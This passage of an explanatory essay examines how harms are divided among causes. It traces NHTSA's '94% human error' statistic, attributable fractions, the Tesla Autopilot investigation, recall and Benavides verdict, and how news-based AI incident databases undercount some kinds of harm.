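In 2005 Congress authorised a new study, this time nationwide. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) reported on 5,471 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million.

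Investigators tried to reach each scene before the police cleared it. They first identified the critical event that made the crash unavoidable, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Then they chose a *critical reason*, normally only one per crash, which NHTSA defined as the immediate reason for the critical event and "often the last failure in the causal chain". They listed other conditions, such as a wet road or a tired driver, as associated factors, without judging whether these had contributed.

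A crash that NHTSA used to illustrate vehicle deficiency shows how much this rule matters. A pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres was overtaking a minivan on a curving highway in the rain. The driver accelerated, felt the back of the truck slip, spun into a concrete barrier and bounced into the minivan. The critical reason was that she was driving too fast for the conditions, so the crash was counted in the total for drivers. Her tyres and the wet road were only associated factors. Under the Indiana rules, the same crash could have counted as human, vehicle and environmental at once.

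NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a two-page fact sheet, gives the final shares as 94 per cent for drivers, 2 per cent each for vehicles and the environment, and 2 per cent unknown. The vehicle share was low partly because investigators had looked only at the outside of each vehicle. In Indiana, the team with the garage found vehicle factors in 12.6 per cent of its crashes, compared with 9.1 per cent for the technicians at the scene. The associated factors also suggest that the shares for vehicles and the environment omit a lot. NHTSA's investigators noted a road-related factor, usually a slick surface, for 16.3 per cent of vehicles, and a vehicle fault, such as bad tyres, for 6.8 per cent.

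### How it became "94% human error"

NHTSA wrote in the fact sheet that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. But in the opening summary the agency called the critical reason "the last event in the crash causal chain", without the word "often". A table that divides crashes among drivers, vehicles and the environment is also easy to mistake for a table of causes.

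Many people made that mistake. Elaine Chao, then the US transportation secretary, repeated the figure on television in January 2018, according to Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020). The Adirondack Daily Enterprise ran a column, *Survey* (2019), under a headline that put the driver "at fault" in 94 per cent of crashes, although the columnist repeated NHTSA's definition in the text. A Maine resident told state legislators that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer, citing the 94 per cent for drivers and the 2 per cent for mechanical failure. He attached the fact sheet, in which NHTSA explains that its investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

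NHTSA also misquoted its own figure. Its web page on automated vehicles, quoted in Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong*, called it a "critical and tragic fact" that human error was behind 94 per cent of serious crashes, a claim clearly useful to makers of self-driving cars.

Safety groups wrote to the transportation secretary to object. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport disasters, called the statistic "dangerous" in an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado. NHTSA took the statistic down within days. In Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy said she objected because blaming drivers for nearly everything lets planners, engineers and regulators avoid responsibility.

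She was right about the misquotation, but her remark that the share "ain't 94 percent" suggests that some lower figure would be correct. Her interviewer had heard safety advocates say 100 per cent, on the grounds that engineers and politicians are human too, and had heard others say zero. Each figure is defensible under some rule for assigning cause. The NTSB's own investigators also tend to name people as causes. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, cites a 2009 study by Holden, which found that they did so in 26 of 27 investigations.

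### Causes that suffice only together

An epidemiological model explains why these shares are so hard to establish. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed that a disease occurs when a set of conditions is complete. He called the set a *sufficient cause* and each condition in it a *component cause*. Removing any one component stops that set from producing the disease, but other sets may produce the same disease.

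Phenylketonuria is a good example. Children with this inherited disorder suffer brain damage if they eat an ordinary diet, because they cannot break down an amino acid found in most protein. A special diet from birth largely prevents the damage. Because the damage needs both the genes and the diet, removing either would prevent nearly all of it, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage is genetic.

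The *attributable fraction* of a cause is the share of harm that would disappear if that cause were gone:

attributable fraction = (harm now − harm without the cause) / harm now

Suppose a county has 100 crashes a year, which come about in four ways:

| Faults the crash needed | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Speeding, worn tyres and a slick road | 30 |
| Speeding and worn tyres | 30 |
| Speeding | 20 |
| A slick road | 20 |

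If nobody sped, 80 of the crashes would not happen, so speeding has an attributable fraction of 80 per cent. Good tyres on every car would prevent 60 crashes, and dry roads would prevent 50, so their fractions are 60 and 50 per cent. The three fractions add up to 190 per cent because some crashes count more than once. The 30 crashes in the top row count three times, since any of the three measures would have prevented them, and the 30 in the next row count twice. All three measures together would prevent only 100 crashes. The sum is the average number of these faults per crash, 1.9.

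For the same reason, the benefit of a measure depends on what other measures have already achieved. Better tyres would prevent 60 crashes today, but none if everyone had already stopped speeding.

A rule that allows one cause per crash brings the total back to 100. In this county, the choice of rule can make any of the three the main cause:

| Rule when a crash has several causes | Speeding | Tyres | Road |
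|---|---|---|---|
| Choose speeding first | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Choose tyres first | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Choose the road first, then tyres | 20 | 30 | 50 |

NHTSA's critical reason usually works like the first row. Drivers are nearly always doing something when a crash becomes unavoidable, whereas a vehicle fault such as worn tyres can have developed months earlier.

Attributable fractions can also add up to less than 100 per cent. Treat and colleagues imagined a driver who has a heart attack just as his car has a mechanical failure, where either alone would have caused the crash. Removing only one would not have prevented the crash, so the crash is attributed to neither, although both were dangerous. They doubted they had encountered such a case.

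### The biggest cause and the best remedy

An attributable fraction is the share of crashes that would be prevented if a cause were removed entirely, which few policies achieve. If a publicity campaign eliminated 5 per cent of the speeding in the imaginary county, it would prevent about 4 crashes. A tyre inspection that caught 30 per cent of the worn tyres would prevent about 18, even though worn tyres have the smaller attributable fraction.

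Some of the best safety measures protect people without addressing the cause of the crash. Baker and Haddon gave airbags as an example, and median barriers are another. A barrier can keep a car out of oncoming traffic whatever made it veer. The barrier in NHTSA's pickup case probably kept the truck out of oncoming traffic, although it also sent the truck back into the minivan.

Treat and colleagues made this point about their own results. They wrote that the best countermeasure for a human cause might well be a change to the vehicle or the road, and suggested better brake lights and radar-operated brakes as remedies for inattention. NHTSA, too, wanted its data on driver error largely to help develop and evaluate technology in cars, such as lane-departure warnings. The people who quoted the 94 per cent as proof that cars were not the problem had its purpose almost backwards. (Technology can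 bring new errors of its own: Homendy said in 2026 that hands-free driving systems do not improve safety because drivers rely on them too much, as Funk (2026), in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*, reports.)

Motorcycle helmets are perhaps the clearest case of a safety measure that works no matter who broke the rules. In *Motorcycle accident cause factors and identification of countermeasures*, Hurt, Ouellet and Thom (1981) investigated more than 900 crashes in Los Angeles. In two-thirds of the collisions between a motorcycle and a car, the car's driver had failed to see the motorcycle and had violated its right of way. An investigator who assigned one cause to each car-motorcycle collision would have blamed the car driver for most of them, but helmets still substantially reduced brain injuries and deaths.

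### Counting the riders who did not crash

The Hurt study also had comparison data on people who had not crashed, which the Indiana researchers knew they lacked. When Treat and colleagues re-examined 46 crashes in which a driver had not looked properly, they found that something had blocked the view in 39 per cent of them. To judge whether that figure is high, they needed to know how often drivers have a blocked view and do not crash. They called their table "merely half the story" and asked for observations of ordinary drivers at intersections.

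Hurt and colleagues made such observations for motorcycles. They returned to 505 of the crash sites at the same time of day and on the same day of the week as the crash, in similar weather. They counted the traffic, photographed passing motorcycles and interviewed 2,310 riders who stopped.

These exposure data make it possible to tell a common characteristic from a dangerous one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 per cent of the riders who crashed had no training. If 30 per cent of the riders passing the same spots had none either, there is no sign that training matters. If only 10 per cent of them had none, the odds of crashing were nearly four times as high for untrained riders:

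odds ratio = (30 / 70) / (10 / 90) = 3.9

Hurt and colleagues found no increase in crash risk among motorcyclists who wore helmets. Opponents of helmets had argued that they cause crashes by limiting what riders can see and hear. The researchers could test this because they had data on riders who passed the crash sites safely as well as on those who crashed. If the effect were large, helmets should have been more common among the riders who crashed. The comparison has a weakness, since riders who wear helmets, or who stop to talk to researchers, may be more careful than the rest.

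Collecting such data is slow and expensive, and researchers have seldom repeated it. The European study MAIDS compared 921 motorcycle crashes with a sample of riders who had not crashed. The next comprehensive study in the United States came only in 2016, according to the NTSB's *Select Risk Factors Associated with Causes of Motorcycle Crashes* (2018).

### What "mainly from misuse" means

The claim that AI harm comes mainly from misuse is as ambiguous as the claim that crashes come mainly from drivers. Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites court cases a chatbot made up. The chatbot's maker had told users to check its answers, so the lawyer's failure to check was careless misuse. His firm had no rule requiring a check, which is a deployment cause. The chatbot's design was also a cause, because it allowed the chatbot to make up cases.

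A rule like NHTSA's, which assigns each case to the last failure, would put a thousand such briefs down entirely to misuse, because the lawyer failed last. If causes may overlap, all thousand count as both misuse and deployment. Whether they also count as design depends on how a design cause is defined. If it can be any property of the chatbot that the harm required, they all count. If it has to be a deficiency, as in Indiana, the coder must decide what a sound chatbot would do. The design share is zero if the coder compares this chatbot with rivals that also sometimes invent cases, but the chatbot is defective if the comparison is with one that looks up every citation before answering. The share of harm put down to design could therefore rise even as chatbots improve, because coders may come to expect more of them.

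Existing analyses of AI incidents differ in the same way. Jiao and colleagues' "most proximal" failure is close to a critical reason, while Hoffmann's coding, which allows several mechanisms per incident, is closer to Indiana's. A figure such as "60 per cent misuse" is unclear unless its author states whether an incident can have several causes, how the single cause is chosen if it can't, and what standard the product had to meet.

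Governments have limited money, so it is reasonable to want figures that help set priorities. NHTSA wanted its survey partly to do this for investments in new technology. Overlapping shares are useful for setting a ceiling on how many crashes a policy can prevent. A policy that only gets worn or broken parts replaced, for example, cannot prevent more crashes than those parts help to cause. In Indiana, such parts helped cause about 13 per cent of crashes, or 25 per cent including causes the team thought merely possible. The man in Maine could have made a reasonable argument from those numbers, even though they are old. NHTSA's 2 per cent is not a ceiling, because it leaves out crashes like the pickup truck's.

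Each cause's share of crashes is a good guide to priorities when each remedy works on only one cause and the remedies remove about the same proportion of their causes for about the same money. This is more often true of narrow categories than broad ones. An engineer can do little with the finding that drivers account for 94 per cent of critical reasons. NHTSA's finding that 22 per cent of crashes began with a vehicle running off the edge of the road is more useful, because electronic stability control may prevent some of these crashes.

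"Misuse" is about as broad a category as "driver". If careful coders found that misuse was a necessary part of 40 per cent of recorded AI incidents, even perfect policing of users could have prevented only those incidents. But changes to the products might have prevented many of them too, along with some of the other 60 per cent.

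## Tesla Autopilot crashes: driver misuse or car design

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning that the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and takes over when the software can't handle a situation. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. On that view, a driver who looks away is misusing the car. NHTSA studied crashes that resulted when drivers stopped watching the road, and concluded that Tesla should have expected drivers to look away and had done too little to keep them watching.

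### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the evidence, which was far better than a newspaper would have. For 446 crashes, investigators studied data logs, crash recorders and video from the cars' cameras. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, though they had video and logs for some.

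The investigators set 489 crashes aside. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, and Autopilot was not fully on or was irrelevant in 81. A further 75 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, a more advanced Tesla system, and they classed 37 as "other". The remaining 131, about one in seven of all the crashes they reviewed, were indeterminate even with Tesla's data.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types, and each type supports both sides of the argument:

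| Type of crash | Crashes | Why it looks like misuse | Why it looks like design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | An attentive driver had time to respond | The car's checks did not keep the driver attentive |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 | Tesla advised against using Autopilot in such conditions | Autopilot worked there anyway, and Tesla has since released an update to reduce such crashes |
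| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | The driver did not notice that the car had stopped steering | Turning the wheel cancelled the steering but left the cruise control on |

The accidental switch-offs barely fit the ordinary meaning of misuse, since the drivers were confused about what the car was doing. But Tesla's recall report listed failing to recognise that Autosteer is off as one way a driver "misuses" it. A coder who followed Tesla's wording would count all 467 crashes as misuse, and one who followed NHTSA's reasoning could also count all 467 as having a design cause.

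The frontal crashes were by far the deadliest, with 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, it had been visible for at least five seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where they could identify the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These figures are good evidence that inattention contributed to the crashes, as both Tesla and NHTSA argue, but weaker evidence that Autopilot made drivers inattentive. Drivers who brake in time mostly don't crash, so late braking is probably common in any collection of frontal crashes. To judge whether 82 per cent is high, NHTSA would have needed the same figure for similar crashes without Autopilot. Treat and colleagues' Indiana study also lacked this kind of comparison.

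### The evidence against the design

The case against Tesla's design rests more on how the car checked whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed despite meeting Autopilot's own criteria for being engaged. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, helps explain how. Researchers at the institute and their colleagues followed 14 people who were new to such systems as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel, so a driver could satisfy it with a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

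NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver steered, then resumed it. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals mostly used words like "assist".

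The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argued in *Tesla's US safety recall highlights concerns over Level 2 assistance systems* (2023) that Level 2 systems in general easily lull drivers into believing that the car can drive itself. If so, Tesla's monitoring was worse than average, but its rivals share the underlying problem, so comparing Tesla with them cannot reveal it.

Tesla replied with crash rates. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes its figures for the last quarter of 2022, which were one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million miles in Teslas without it. On these figures, drivers using Autopilot crashed less than a third as often per mile. But Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or oncoming traffic and usually have fewer crashes per mile than other roads,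 so much of the difference may come from the roads. NHTSA also noted that Tesla learns mainly of crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to police.

Even a fair comparison of this kind would not settle the argument about design, because Autopilot could be safer than unaided driving and still lead to deaths that better monitoring would have prevented.

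### A recall without a stated cause

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Tesla entered "NR", for "not reported", in the form's field for the cause of the defect.

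The remedy was a software update that made some alerts larger and checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they turned on Autopilot, and when they were near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers whom the system repeatedly had to cut off would lose Autopilot for a week. To address the accidental switch-offs, turning the wheel would now cancel the cruise control along with the automatic steering, and the car would slow down noticeably.

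NHTSA opened another investigation, into whether the update worked, on the day it closed its earlier one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out its doubts. The fix for accidental switch-offs was optional on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off, even while driving. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. It had counted 20 crashes of the three familiar types in updated cars.

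Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded from this letter that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The warning tests and the optional fix support his conclusion better than the crash count does. NHTSA recorded 216 crashes of these types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, and 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. The comparison suggests a large improvement, but it is unreliable too, because the later count was preliminary and the update did not reach every car at once.

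NHTSA needed exposure data, so it asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, in cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had estimated the percentage of crashes the new features would prevent. Such an estimate is close to an attributable fraction, the share of crashes due to the weak controls, which is the number most relevant to the dispute. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that Tesla answered in July 2024 but requested confidentiality for its whole response, so there is no public version.

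By January 2026 about 99 per cent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion about whether the update worked.

### How a jury divided the blame

After a crash in Florida, a jury assigned the driver and Tesla each a numerical share of the responsibility. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays an account from the electric-car site Electrek. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on. While he was bending down to pick up his phone, the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

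In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

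The jury's percentages are judgments of how much blame each party deserved, so the verdict does not mean that car design caused a third of the harm. If McGee had been watching the road, the crash would almost certainly not have happened. It would probably not have happened either if the car had refused to run Autopilot on a road with junctions. Each cause could therefore have an attributable fraction close to 100 per cent for this crash. Shares of legal responsibility, however, have to add up to 100 per cent because the court uses them to divide liability.

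Suppose there were 100 crashes like this one, and that attentive drivers would have prevented 95 of them and better monitoring would have prevented 60. A jury could reasonably assign Tesla 33 per cent of the blame in every case, because looking for a phone at 62 miles an hour is worse behaviour than selling a car with weak monitoring. Someone who took the 33 per cent as an attributable fraction would expect better monitoring to prevent 33 crashes instead of 60. The punitive damages are even less informative about causes, because the jury imposed them on Tesla alone, to punish its conduct.

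If coders followed the jury but could record only one cause, they would file the crash under the driver and lose Tesla's share.

### A Haddon matrix for the Benavides crash

A Haddon matrix avoids this problem because it can include both. The one below combines the physical and social environment in one column, and its first column covers the driver as well as the people harmed. "News" marks information that press reports, and therefore an AIID entry, could contain. "Logs" marks questions that might be answerable from the car's data.

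| Phase | People | Car and software | Road and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | News: McGee bent down for his phone | News: Autopilot was on. NHTSA: its checks on attention were weak | News: there was a red light and a stop sign ahead. Tesla: Autosteer was for controlled-access highways |
| During | News: two people were in harm's way. Logs: did McGee brake or steer? | News: the car was going about 62 mph. Logs: did it detect the junction, warn him or brake? | News: a parked SUV was in the car's path |
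| After | News: Benavides died and Angulo was badly injured | Logs: did the car alert anyone and save its data? | News: a jury divided the blame. Investigator: how soon did medical help arrive? |

News reports can supply something for eight of the nine cells, but this makes the AIID look more informative than it is, because the account dates from 2026, after a trial had examined the crash. An entry written in the week of the crash might have included little more than the deaths, the junction and the driver's own story.

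The missing facts are also the most useful for separating design from misuse. Tesla's account looks much stronger if the car sounded an alarm for several seconds and McGee ignored it than if the car gave no warning. The entry for weak monitoring is a general finding about Autopilot. NHTSA reached it by testing cars and comparing manufacturers, and a reporter at the scene could not have established it.

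Several cells of the matrix contain possible remedies that would not have required McGee to behave better. Tesla could have restricted Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. Better automatic braking might have slowed the car before impact, and a different junction layout might have forced drivers to slow down earlier. Tesla's recall didn't confine Autosteer to highways, and the company argued that customers are "far safer by having the choice to decide" when to use it.

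### When an investigator changes the story

A more recent crash shows how far an entry based on early reports can mislead. A Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the crash as Incident 1552, under the title "Tesla Driver Reportedly Said Driver-Assistance Mode Was Engaged During Fatal Texas Home Crash". Someone coding causes from that title would probably suspect the software. The NTSB later found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

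The AIID's editors were careful to write "reportedly said", and the driver's statement may have been true until he or she pressed the pedal. But the finding makes the driver, rather than the software, the most obvious cause. Crashes are unusual among AI incidents because they have public investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that most incidents in the AIID have no official investigation report, so in other fields a first impression like this one would often go uncorrected.

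### Foreseeable misuse

NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Automotive safety engineers also use the term "foreseeable misuse". *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) follows the international standard ISO 21448 in defining misuse, and treats misuse as foreseeable if the manufacturer could anticipate it from the best available knowledge of the system's design and of how drivers behave.

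Under this definition, the driver's act is still misuse, but the manufacturer has to treat it as one of the conditions in which the product will operate, like rain. Engineers can include the act in a test. The simulation paper does this with a driving simulator, where researchers stage a misuse scenario and check whether the car clearly shows the driver what it is doing and what he has to do. They can then ask how the same driver would have fared with a different interface, as well as whether he broke the rules.

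Tesla had good reason to expect drivers to be inattentive. NHTSA had been asking the company about crashes into emergency vehicles since 2021, and a system that handles most of the driving gives drivers little to do. Other manufacturers had also shown that a less permissive design was possible. On this evidence, NHTSA was right to treat driver inattention as a design problem, although its public documents do not show how many crashes a better design would have prevented.

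One objection is that no manufacturer can prevent every kind of misuse. InsideEVs describes how owners of older Teslas could jam an orange or a ball into the steering wheel to make the sensor register a hand. Tesla addressed this trick in later models, but a determined driver can look for another. Each new safeguard also gives careful drivers more alarms and lockouts. If Autopilot does make driving safer, and stricter monitoring annoys people so much that they stop using Autopilot, the monitoring could cause more crashes than it prevents.

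Foreseeability is also a loose standard. With two million cars on the road, somebody will eventually try almost anything, and after a crash nearly any misuse looks predictable. If a company had to prevent every misuse it could imagine, it would be responsible for whatever its customers did.

This reply works well for the driver with the orange, who deliberately defeated a safeguard. It works less well for a driver whose attention drifts after an hour of smooth motorway driving, because that takes no ingenuity and the design encourages it. NHTSA's closing documents don't include how many of the 467 crashes involved drivers who had tricked the sensor. It is reasonable to hold a manufacturer responsible only for misuse that is common and that it could reduce without burdening everyone else too much. Other companies' products show the minimum that is feasible, though a whole industry can do less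 than it could.

A coder applying that limit to a single incident would need to know what the manufacturer knew, what alternatives it had and how much harm those alternatives would have prevented. NHTSA spent more than two and a half years on the first two questions, and could legally compel Tesla and its rivals to answer. A good answer to the third, if one exists, may be in the reply that Tesla asked NHTSA to keep confidential.

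## News reports as a source: which harms get counted

Unlike NHTSA, the AIID's editors can't compel anyone to answer them, and depend on what journalists, courts and public bodies choose to publish.

Two neighbouring entries from November 2026 in the AI Incident Database count equally in a tally of incidents by cause, although they differ in scale and in how long they took to reach the database. Incident 1825 is a crash in Toyooka, Japan. On 9 November, the first day of its passenger service, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, injuring nobody. The city posted a notice suspending the service, and the database lists the crash under 14 November, five days after it happened. Incident 1824, listed under the same date, is a romance scam in Taiwan that began about four years earlier, in 2022. Prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026 and allege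 that the gang used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 victims.

### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. The table below applies them to the Toyooka bus and to a hypothetical case based on one of theirs, a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes.

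| Filter | Self-driving bus | Credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | Passengers felt the collision | Applicants see only a refusal |
| Someone attributes it to AI | Everyone knew the bus drove itself | Few applicants know that a model scored them |
| A record survives | The city noted the time and place | The lender has the scores, but nobody compares postcodes |
| Someone discloses it | The city posted a notice | The lender has no reason to |
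| The database picks it up | The notice was there to find | There is nothing to find |
| It fits the definition | Yes, as a harm or near harm | Yes, if it ever got this far |

The effects of the six filters multiply, so a moderate difference at each one produces a large difference in the count. If 80 per cent of one kind of harm passed each filter, 26 per cent would reach the database. If half of another kind passed each one, less than 2 per cent would. The database would then count the first kind about seventeen times as often, even if both were equally common.

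News reports are most likely to cover acute, novel and obviously AI-related harms to English-speaking people with the means to complain, and least likely to cover slow, diffuse harms to poorer or more remote people. This probably favours misuse and spectacular malfunctions over deployment causes, since a badly chosen scoring system hurts many people slightly, but none of them enough to make the news. News reports may still miss a lot of misuse, because many fraud victims never complain to anyone.

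The fifth filter depends on few people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AIID, it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them, or 84 per cent. Most contributors come across an article and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. Editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. They still did this by hand when *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposed software to help.

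The AI Incident Database's first entries came mostly from a research assistant who took keywords from two existing lists of AI failures, searched Google and read the promising links on the first three pages of results. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says readers should treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", not of all known incidents.

### What one editor's search can do

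The Kosovo cluster of mid-2026 began with news about AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election. Atherton, the editor, then read more local coverage and searched back through it for earlier incidents that the foreign press had ignored.

Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo. Fourteen of these are among the 25 incidents in Atherton's category of political influence operations. Without them, the category would have made up 8 per cent of the quarter's additions instead of 17. Atherton would have found some of the Kosovo incidents anyway, but much of the apparent growth in this kind of misuse came from one person's decision about what to read.

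Atherton had done something similar in the previous quarter, when he searched news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans and Southeastern Europe. The largest category that quarter was scams using synthetic media, with 22 incidents. Nine were from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and mostly involved fake endorsements of medical products, some dating back to 2023. He points out that tracking only the most visible English-language stories would miss these local reports.

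These searches make the database better as an archive but harder to use as a statistical series. The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, then 109 and 148 in the next two quarters. The totals don't show how much of the 36 per cent rise in the last quarter came from an increase in AI incidents and how much came from Atherton's searches.

In a few months of work, one editor found a cluster in a country of fewer than two million people. Unsearched countries with elections, social media and a press that publishes in a less widely read language presumably have clusters too.

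### Incidents without a maker

An incident can be recorded in the database without the facts that would point to a design cause. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a report for TIME, Booth (2026) writes that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that this happens so often with scams because the news story names Facebook or Instagram, where the victim saw the advertisement, but not the tool that made the fake video.

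Coders are likely to record such a story as misuse because that is the only cause they can see, although Hoffmann left 48 similar cases undetermined.

The gap becomes more serious when researchers study companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the records named no provider or deployer for 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use. Because they wanted to compare incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, they could keep only incidents linked to a company that files them. Malicious use made up 43 per cent of their 9,001 incidents but 8 per cent of the 1,901 they could match, while the share for safety failures and limitations rose from 13 to 30 per cent. Someone who saw only the matched incidents would conclude that misuse was a small part of the problem.

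### Newspapers against injury records

Injury researchers have an advantage here because they can compare newspapers with police files, death certificates and hospital records. Connor and Wesolowski did this in *Newspaper framing of fatal motor vehicle crashes in four Midwestern cities in the United States, 1999–2000* (2004). The newspapers they read covered 278 fatal crashes, about a third of the 846 listed in the federal register for the same places and years.

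The two-thirds of crashes missing from the papers differed systematically from those they covered. Papers were most likely to cover a crash if a surviving driver could be blamed, and they assigned blame in 90 per cent of the crashes they covered. They under-reported seat belt use and misrepresented the roles of alcohol and teenage drivers. Connor and Wesolowski concluded that the papers presented crashes as dramas with a victim and a villain.

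Homicide coverage in Los Angeles had similar gaps. *News media coverage and the epidemiology of homicide* (Sorenson, Manz and Berk, 1998) compared stories in the Los Angeles Times with official records of more than 9,000 killings in the county. The newspaper gave disproportionate coverage to killings of women, children and old people, killings by strangers, and killings in richer neighbourhoods. It gave disproportionately little to killings of Black and Hispanic people and killings by a partner.

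These studies are old, and they concern American newspapers writing about familiar kinds of death. If reporters treat AI the same way, they will prefer harms with an identifiable culprit, which would inflate the share of harms attributed to misuse. But AI is news in itself, so reporters might instead lead with the software in an otherwise ordinary fraud or car crash. Nobody has compared AI stories with a complete set of records across all kinds of harm, so we can only guess at the direction of the bias.

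The evidence that news reports lack detail is stronger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that news-based databases mostly hold high-level facts. In its example, a chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities, and coders attributed them to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data it learned from. To be more precise, the coders would have needed details such as the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training, which reporters rarely see.

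### When the news beats the official count

News-based data can be better than official data, as it is for killings by US police. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics and news-media-based data sources* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared two lists of these deaths for 2015. The government's list came from death certificates, while the Guardian newspaper built its list, The Counted, from news reports, its own reporting and tips from readers.

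The Counted listed 1,086 deaths and the official data listed 523. The deaths missing from the official data had death certificates, but government coders had not classed them as killings by police, often because the certificate did not mention the police. The official data was especially likely to miss deaths from causes other than gunshots, such as Tasers, and it missed more deaths in poorer counties.

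News reports worked well here for reasons that apply to only some AI harms. A killing by police is sudden, happens in a known place and leaves a body, and local papers nearly always report it. The Guardian's staff also looked for every case, as Atherton did in Kosovo, rather than waiting for submissions. A fatal robotaxi crash has most of these features, but a wrongly refused loan has none.

The official list failed at attribution, Mengesha and colleagues' second filter, because the state recorded the death but not who had caused it. A compulsory reporting system for AI could fail in the same way if a hospital reported a wrong dose without mentioning that software had recommended it.

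### Correcting the shares

If researchers knew how likely each kind of harm was to reach the database, they could correct for it. Let *n* be the number of recorded incidents with a given cause and *p* the chance that such an incident gets recorded. Dividing *n* by *p* estimates how many really happened, and the true share of cause *i* is then:

true share of cause i = (nᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(nⱼ / pⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the causes. The formula assumes that each incident has one cause, or at least that coders have put each one in a single category. Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented:

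| Cause | Recorded | Chance of being recorded | Estimated true number | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 50 | 10% | 500 | 16% |
| Design | 30 | 5% | 600 | 19% |
| Deployment | 20 | 1% | 2,000 | 65% |

Misuse is the least common cause but accounts for half of the recorded incidents, and deployment, the most common cause, accounts for the fewest.

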